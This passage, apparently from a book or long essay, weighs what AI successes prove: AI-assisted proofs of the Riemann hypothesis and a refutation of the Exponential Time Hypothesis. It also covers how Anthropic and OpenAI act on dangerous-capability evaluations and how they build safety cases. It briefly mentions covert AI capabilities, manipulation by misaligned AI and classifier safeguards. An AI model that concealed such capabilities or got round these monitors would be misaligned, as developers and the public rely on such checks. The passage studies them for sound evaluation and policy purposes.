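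Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the AI that helped find the proof also helped check it. The verdict didn't depend on Claude's opinion, though, because the checkers are ordinary programs that give the same answer whoever runs them, and many people ran them. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of only 76,000 lines, which passed the same kinds of check.

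### What the Riemann proof refutes

The proof is a counterexample to the universal claim that AI cannot contribute to proving a major open conjecture. The falsification asymmetry applies fully here. A sceptic could save the claim only by blaming an auxiliary assumption, which Duhem said is always possible, but the proof leaves very few to blame. The chance ε that so many separate checks have all accepted a false proof is tiny, so Kaur's ratio 1/ε is very large. Because the proof is permanent, any doubter can check it again without repeating the discovery.

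Lean cannot check the assumption that Claude really contributed, but the size of the proof is good evidence for part of it. Hales reports that people needed about 20 work-years to write the roughly 500,000-line formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. At that pace, this proof's 17 million lines would take 680 work-years, so a machine must have written most of them.

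Readers have to rely on Alpöge's announcement to learn where the ideas came from. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes it at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge writes that he set out to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work to the right analogous situation, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with a startling choice for the length of a chain of constructions at the centre of the argument. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so he has a reason to praise it, but his account seems believable because mathematicians rarely give away credit for the most famous result in their field.

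However, Lean certifies only the theorem, not what people say about how they found it, and part of the announcement was inaccurate. Alpöge wrote that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted three days later that this was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the real figure was about 60,000.

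### Could Claude have done it alone?

Alpöge guided the work over several months, so the proof does not by itself show what Claude can do unaided. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, says that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have done it alone. The proof doesn't establish that either, because only removing the guidance would show whether it was necessary, as with the hint in the TaskRabbit run. Persiflage (2026), a number theorist writing in the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, doesn't know how much of Alpöge's success reflects skill in using AI and how much reflects better models and more computing power, but suspects it was some of both.

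To test whether Claude needed the guidance, researchers would have to use a model without internet access whose training ended before the proof came out, because any later model may have been trained on the proof.

Better evidence about unaided work comes from a month earlier, when AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that there is a fixed number c greater than zero such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. If they were right, a better algorithm might reduce the exponent from n to 0.1n, for example, but no algorithm could reduce it below cn.

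Since this is a claim about all algorithms, a single algorithm can refute it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents one whose running-time exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. The refutation also needed a proof, because the bound has to hold for all large inputs and running the program on examples could not establish that. According to the paper, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", after producing 14 million tokens of text. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

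If that statement is accurate, the result refutes the claim that AI can't settle a major open conjecture unless a person guides the search. "No human input" presumably means no input after someone set the problem, since people at least built the model and decided to run it. Outsiders can't check the claim of no human input the way they can check the proof. But OpenAI's model found a similar algorithm the same day, so the discovery did not depend on a single company's staff.

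The formal statements needed more attention here than in the Riemann case, because Mathlib had no vetted version. Anthropic used AI models to compare its Lean statement with its paper. OpenAI's Lean proof covered a slightly slower algorithm than its paper did, but one still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Novaknown reports that volunteers then read both companies' statements. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider confirmed that OpenAI's statement correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound.

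Other researchers also found proofs that are easier for people to follow. Within days, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow pointed to two of them in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) and wrote that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". By late November there was an elementary refutation, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

The refutation is also narrow. Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The proof is therefore consistent with the claim that AI has not made 3-SAT any faster to solve in practice.

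### How many problems did the models attempt?

Neither result shows how often models succeed at open problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). We can't work out a success rate from that count alone, because it would be about 75% if the models had attempted 500 problems and about 0.75% if they had attempted 50,000.

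Companies may also announce results on whichever famous problems suit their models. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that this suspicion was reasonable for earlier results but not for the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named for decades as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He is right that choosing the target in advance makes the success more impressive. But this is one problem, and measuring a success rate requires a list of problems chosen in advance, a limit on the attempts at each, and a published count of the failures.

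A low success rate may hardly matter in mathematics, because Lean can easily pick out one correct proof from many bad ones. Other work, such as designing a good experiment, has no such checker. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about tasks where right answers are hard to recognise.

A single success is more decisive when its check is more reliable and its claim is narrower. Some tests for dangerous capabilities come fairly close to Lean's standard of reliability. For example, a tester can hide a random password on a protected computer, and a model that reports it has almost certainly broken in, provided nobody left the password somewhere easier to find. Checking a written plan for making a virus is much less reliable, because the grader has to judge whether the plan would work. If an expert approves one in ten unworkable plans, an approval is at most ten times as likely from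 a model that can write workable plans as from one that can't. Even a perfect grader would establish only that the plan works, not that a novice could carry it out.

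## Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4: acting before proof

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. It chose a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which were stricter than those it had used for any earlier model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that Opus 4 needed these safeguards, but "could not rule out the need" for them. It acted because it had not shown that the model lacked a dangerous ability.

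### A promise to act without proof

Anthropic was following its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which lists capability thresholds, or levels of ability at which the company's existing safeguards would no longer be enough. The relevant threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them.

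Before releasing a much more capable model under its ordinary safeguards, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold. This required four things:

1. Identify the most likely and most serious ways to misuse the model, and argue that the list leaves out nothing important.
2. Run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and check that a fault in the tests did not cause its failures.
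3. Try to elicit the skills with the resources a realistic attacker would have, using a version of the model without safety training.
4. Forecast how much further training and better elicitation will raise the scores before the next full round of tests.

If Anthropic could not show this, it had promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would therefore treat a model of uncertain ability like a dangerous one. According to a footnote in the policy, this uncertainty could last for a substantial period.

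In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, describes the risk the company could not rule out. He imagines a novice terrorist like Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, using a model to make a far more destructive weapon.

### Mixed results

Anthropic reports the Claude 4 models' test results in a system card, which gives a threshold for concern on most of the biological tests.

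| Test | Mark | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Written plans for acquiring a biological weapon | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times or more means significant extra risk | 2.53 times |
| Long virology exercise 1 | Below 50% rules the ability out; above 80% counts as reaching it | 83% |
| Long virology exercise 2 | The same | 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | The experts' average, about 22% | Above it |
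| Questions about biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Designing DNA that suppliers' safety checks would miss | A complete, workable design for at least one pathogen | None |
| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Three of four |

The score for written plans was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided it was too close to 2.8 to rule the ability out. That seems reasonable, because the groups were small. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. If the control group had averaged 22.5%, the ratio would have been 2.8, and in a group of ten, one person scoring 25 points lower would have been enough to cause that.

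On one virology exercise, Opus 4 scored high enough to count as having the ability. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had reached the threshold, because other evidence suggested it had not. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every participant in the trial of written plans also made critical errors.

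Only the DNA test had a threshold that a single success could meet, and Anthropic had built the existence-proof argument into that threshold. No model completed the task in any trial.

Anthropic had thresholds for most of the tests but no stated rule for combining the results, and the thresholds alone did not determine the decision. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released at the same time, scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology exercises, too high for either result to rule the ability out. Anthropic still kept it under the ordinary safeguards, partly because its ratio on the written plans was only 1.70.

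*Claude 4 You* points out that nobody could have reached the threshold in the trial of written plans, since five times the control group's 25% is 125%. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would have required a score of 105% if it meant a difference of 80 percentage points. No result could therefore have shown that Opus 4 was above the threshold, though the trial could have shown that it was below. An Anthropic employee replied that the company used several measures and knew that this one was "a bit weird in the way it caps out". The flaw did not undermine Anthropic's decision, which required only that the company could not rule the ability out.

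Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked more broadly whether such tests tell us much about real attacks. Anthropic admits that it does not know how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, or how much hands-on laboratory skill matters. These doubts make it harder to show either that a model is dangerous or that it is not, so they count in favour of safeguards under a policy that requires the company to prove inability.

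### OpenAI's "High" rating

Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". In *ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI says it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this, but chose to treat it as High and turn on the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI repeats this reasoning for its next leading model in *GPT-5*.

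No new success seems to have prompted the rating. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *ChatGPT Agent*, found that the system performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI had not rated o3 as High. The company may have given weight to the agent's ability to act on the web or become less willing to accept the same uncertainty.

OpenAI had conceded in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published a month earlier, that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people make biological weapons, but it wanted to prepare anyway because of the stakes. BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* quotes OpenAI's view that it would be unacceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding which safeguards were sufficient. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that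 works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends that other developers follow OpenAI's example.

### The thresholds in 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five conditions that a risk must meet: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. The framework has two thresholds, High and, above it, Critical.

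In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can either find previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. One successful attack cannot meet the first condition, which requires many systems, but it might meet the second.

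OpenAI based its announcement on preliminary tests from the previous few days. In response, it isolated its test environments, monitored the model's use more closely, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security rules.

Anthropic has barely changed the wording of its biological threshold, but it has changed what happens when a model crosses it. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to apply a defined set of safeguards or restrict the model. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy also committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, recommends that any developer whose model crosses a threshold make "a strong argument" that the risk remains low. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow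 these industry-wide recommendations on its own, since a pause by one careful company could leave less careful ones in the lead.

Anthropic promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as those it introduced with Opus 4. It will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months on whether its models have crossed any thresholds and whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

A more recent decision relied even less on observed success. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, and the company counts it as met if it observes or expects such a doubling. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared this threshold met in a financial filing on 10 November, based on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, Anthropic had said in its system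 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because the system card covers only Mythos 5.2, while the filing is about future progress.

### A rule for decisions

Popper's asymmetry cannot justify these decisions, because neither company had a clear counterexample to the claim that its model lacked the ability. The best defence of acting early, and of giving one success more weight than many failures, is based on their consequences.

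Once someone shows that a task is possible, others will try to do it more reliably. For example, Claude's success rate in the hacking tests by Air and colleagues rose from 6% to 81% in nine months.

Users also keep finding better ways to elicit a model's abilities after its developer has finished testing. Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore required a margin for techniques that a moderately resourced group might apply in the following months. It also required the company to consider a full new assessment once six months of such improvements had accumulated.

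Some of the harms are irreversible. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that misuse is less serious if a model runs on its developer's own servers, because small cases will probably come to light first and the developer can then withdraw the model. This objection works well for fraud but less well for biological weapons, where the first case anyone notices might be an epidemic. It does not apply to a model whose weights anyone can download.

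These reasons make a missed danger more expensive than a false alarm, and a simple calculation shows how much that matters. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, C1 the cost of a false alarm, and C2 the cost of missing a real danger. If the developer adds safeguards, it wastes C1 when the model is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If it does nothing, it suffers C2 when the model is dangerous, so the expected cost is p × C2. Acting is cheaper when

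p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1

which is the same as

p > C1/(C1 + C2)

Suppose a developer starts with a probability of 0.2% that its model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 499. The model then passes a test that a dangerous model is 20 times as likely to pass as a harmless one. This likelihood ratio raises the odds to 20 to 499, or a probability of 20/519, about 3.9%.

If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add the safeguards when the probability of danger exceeds 1/101, or about 1%, so 3.9% is high enough. If a missed danger is only 10 times as bad, the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%, and 3.9% is too low. The decision changes when a missed danger is about 25 times as bad as a false alarm.

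If omitting needed safeguards were only as harmful as adding unneeded ones, the developer would need a probability above 50% to justify acting, and so a success with a likelihood ratio above 499. If omitting them were 100 times as harmful, a likelihood ratio of 5 would be enough. One imperfect success can therefore justify action without proving that the model has the capability.

Whether to act depends heavily on the starting probability, which nobody can measure well. If the developer starts at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the same success raises the probability to only 0.4%, too low to justify acting even if a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm. Two people can therefore agree on the test result and on how harmful each error would be, and still disagree about whether to act.

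The calculation also assumes that the safeguards would prevent all of the harm. If they prevented only a fifth of it, acting would avert 20 times as much harm as a false alarm causes, instead of 100 times. The threshold would rise to 1/21, or 4.8%, and a probability of 3.9% would no longer justify the safeguards.

### What false alarms cost

If a developer always acts on a 3.9% probability that a model is dangerous, about 25 of every 26 such models will be harmless. The policy can still be right, just as it can make sense to insure a house that will probably never burn, but the false alarms do burden someone.

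Anthropic limited the burden on itself by adding classifiers to Opus 4 instead of delaying the model until it had an answer. These are separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous biological content. They required a moderate amount of extra computing power, and vetted organisations could get exemptions. But Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* acknowledges that the classifiers may occasionally block legitimate questions, which might delay a vaccine researcher by an afternoon.

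Withholding the model would have been a far greater loss than using the classifiers. If it were 20 times as great, a miss 100 times as bad as using the classifiers would be only five times as bad as withholding the model. The threshold for withholding would then be 1/6, or about 17%. Evidence that justifies a minor precaution can therefore be much too weak to justify a more burdensome one.

Some lost benefits are irreversible too. If delaying a model by a year also delays a useful drug, some patients will die before they can get it. Anyone who counts only the deaths a model might cause will set the threshold for action too low.

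False alarms also make people less likely to believe later warnings. Suppose a missed danger does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm does directly, and each false alarm reduces the chance that people act on a later, equally serious danger by one percentage point. That adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the harm from the false alarm, doubling it, and raises the threshold for acting from 1% to about 2%. If each false alarm reduces the chance by five points, the threshold rises to 5.7%, and the developer in our example should no longer act.

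Press coverage makes this problem worse when it reports a precaution as a finding. Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI's High rating for ChatGPT agent "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, although OpenAI had said it lacked definitive evidence of this. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who acknowledged that some people already doubt that the biological risk is real. They will doubt it more if they remember repeated announcements that a model can help make weapons and no harm followed.

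Developers can limit the damage by saying clearly that an alarm is precautionary and by publishing what they later find. Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the stricter safeguards if the model proved to be below the threshold. The Active Site trial, whose models included Opus 4, found no significant uplift on its main outcome. This result does not make the May 2025 decision a mistake, because it came later and did not settle the question.

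### Answering a positive result

A developer can set out its reasons for releasing a model in a safety case. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that deploying a particular AI system in a particular context will not create an unacceptable risk. All or part of a safety case can be an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. Other safety cases argue that safeguards would stop the model, or that it would not try.

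Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents part of its argument as numbered claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. The numbering helps readers identify which claim a surprising result contradicts.

Suppose a developer's inability argument claims that no amateur could use its model to break into a well-defended company network. A tester then reports that the model did so once, on a test network. The developer should respond in roughly this order:

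1. **Reproduce it.** Run the model many more times under the same conditions. A few failures will not show that the success was a fluke, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail 20 times in a row in about 36% of such series.
2. **Check the grader.** If the tester relied on a hidden password, make sure that the model could not have read it without breaking in.
3. **Remove the help.** If the tester told the model which server to attack, run it again without the hint. But if an amateur could easily supply the same hint, it belongs in the test, and the success counts.
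4. **Measure the success rate.** Decide how many attempts a real attacker could make before the defenders noticed, and estimate the chance that at least one would succeed.
5. **Withdraw the claim, narrow it or rebut the result.** If the password was lying in an open folder, the developer can rebut the result. If the model succeeded only with hints that take an expert to write, the developer can narrow the claim to attacks without expert help. If an amateur could get the same result, the developer has to withdraw the claim.

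These checks may take months, so if the probability of danger already exceeds the threshold for action, the developer should put safeguards in place before starting them. It can remove the safeguards if the result turns out to be false.

A developer that withdraws an inability claim can still justify a release by arguing that its safeguards are good enough, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. According to the LessWrong analysis of that release, this was the first time OpenAI relied on its safeguards to call a system safe, rather than only on the system's lack of dangerous abilities. A developer that relies on safeguards has to test them as carefully as it tested the model.

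### When narrowing becomes an excuse

Narrowing a claim is often honest. Someone who says that all swans are white, and then learns that Australia has black ones, may reasonably say that all European swans are white. But a developer can also narrow a claim just enough to escape each new counterexample. Suppose a developer says that its model can't break into networks, and the model then breaks into a test network. The developer could reply that it meant networks with full-time security staff. If the model then breaks into one of those, the developer could exclude that case too because the attack happened on a Saturday.

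Each of the narrower claims may be true, but no result will ever count against the developer's argument, and the argument covers fewer and fewer of the risks to people. Popper called such rescues ad hoc, and he accepted a new assumption only if it left the theory no harder to test. In a safety case, the narrower claim must also justify the release. The claim that a model cannot break into company networks on weekdays is easy to test, but it doesn't justify releasing the model, because attackers can work at weekends.

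Anthropic (2026) records that on 14 May 2025, shortly before releasing Opus 4, the company narrowed the security requirements of ASL-3. Security previously had to withstand sophisticated insiders unless they worked for a state, but after the change it didn't have to withstand sophisticated insiders at all. Anthropic explained that the danger it feared involved many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft by an employee. This is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had said it a year earlier. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of weakening its promises just as they were about to apply.

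Anthropic also revised its threshold for AI research in July 2026. Under the revision, the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. This appears to narrow the threshold, since some readers would have counted that case. The change did not serve to avoid a positive finding, though, because Anthropic announced four months later that it had met the revised threshold.

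Fixing thresholds in advance makes it much harder to narrow a claim ad hoc. Before testing, a developer can publish the exact claim, the conditions, the grader, the number of attempts, the result that would refute the claim, and what it will do if that happens. If the published claim covers all well-defended networks at all times, the developer can't treat the attack on a Saturday as an exception. It can still change the claim, but everyone will see that it did so after the test refuted the original.

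Vague wording removes much of this protection. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is very unclear how much assurance OpenAI requires from its safeguards against misuse. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi makes the related complaint that Anthropic's 2026 policy broke promises people had relied on and is designed mainly for flexibility.

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped tying its thresholds to tests chosen in advance, for the fair reason that such tests may miss new risks or indicate danger too early. The Virology Capabilities Test illustrates the second problem, since the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had also beaten the experts' average on it, although Anthropic judged that model well below the biological threshold. A developer can deal with this by keeping the threshold fixed and replacing outdated tests, provided it announces each replacement before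 it sees the new model's results.

It also helps to decide in advance what to do when results are unclear. Before Anthropic tested Opus 4, its policy required stricter safeguards if the company could not show that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic therefore did not need to settle whether 83% on one virology exercise outweighed 17 out of 33 on a set of questions.
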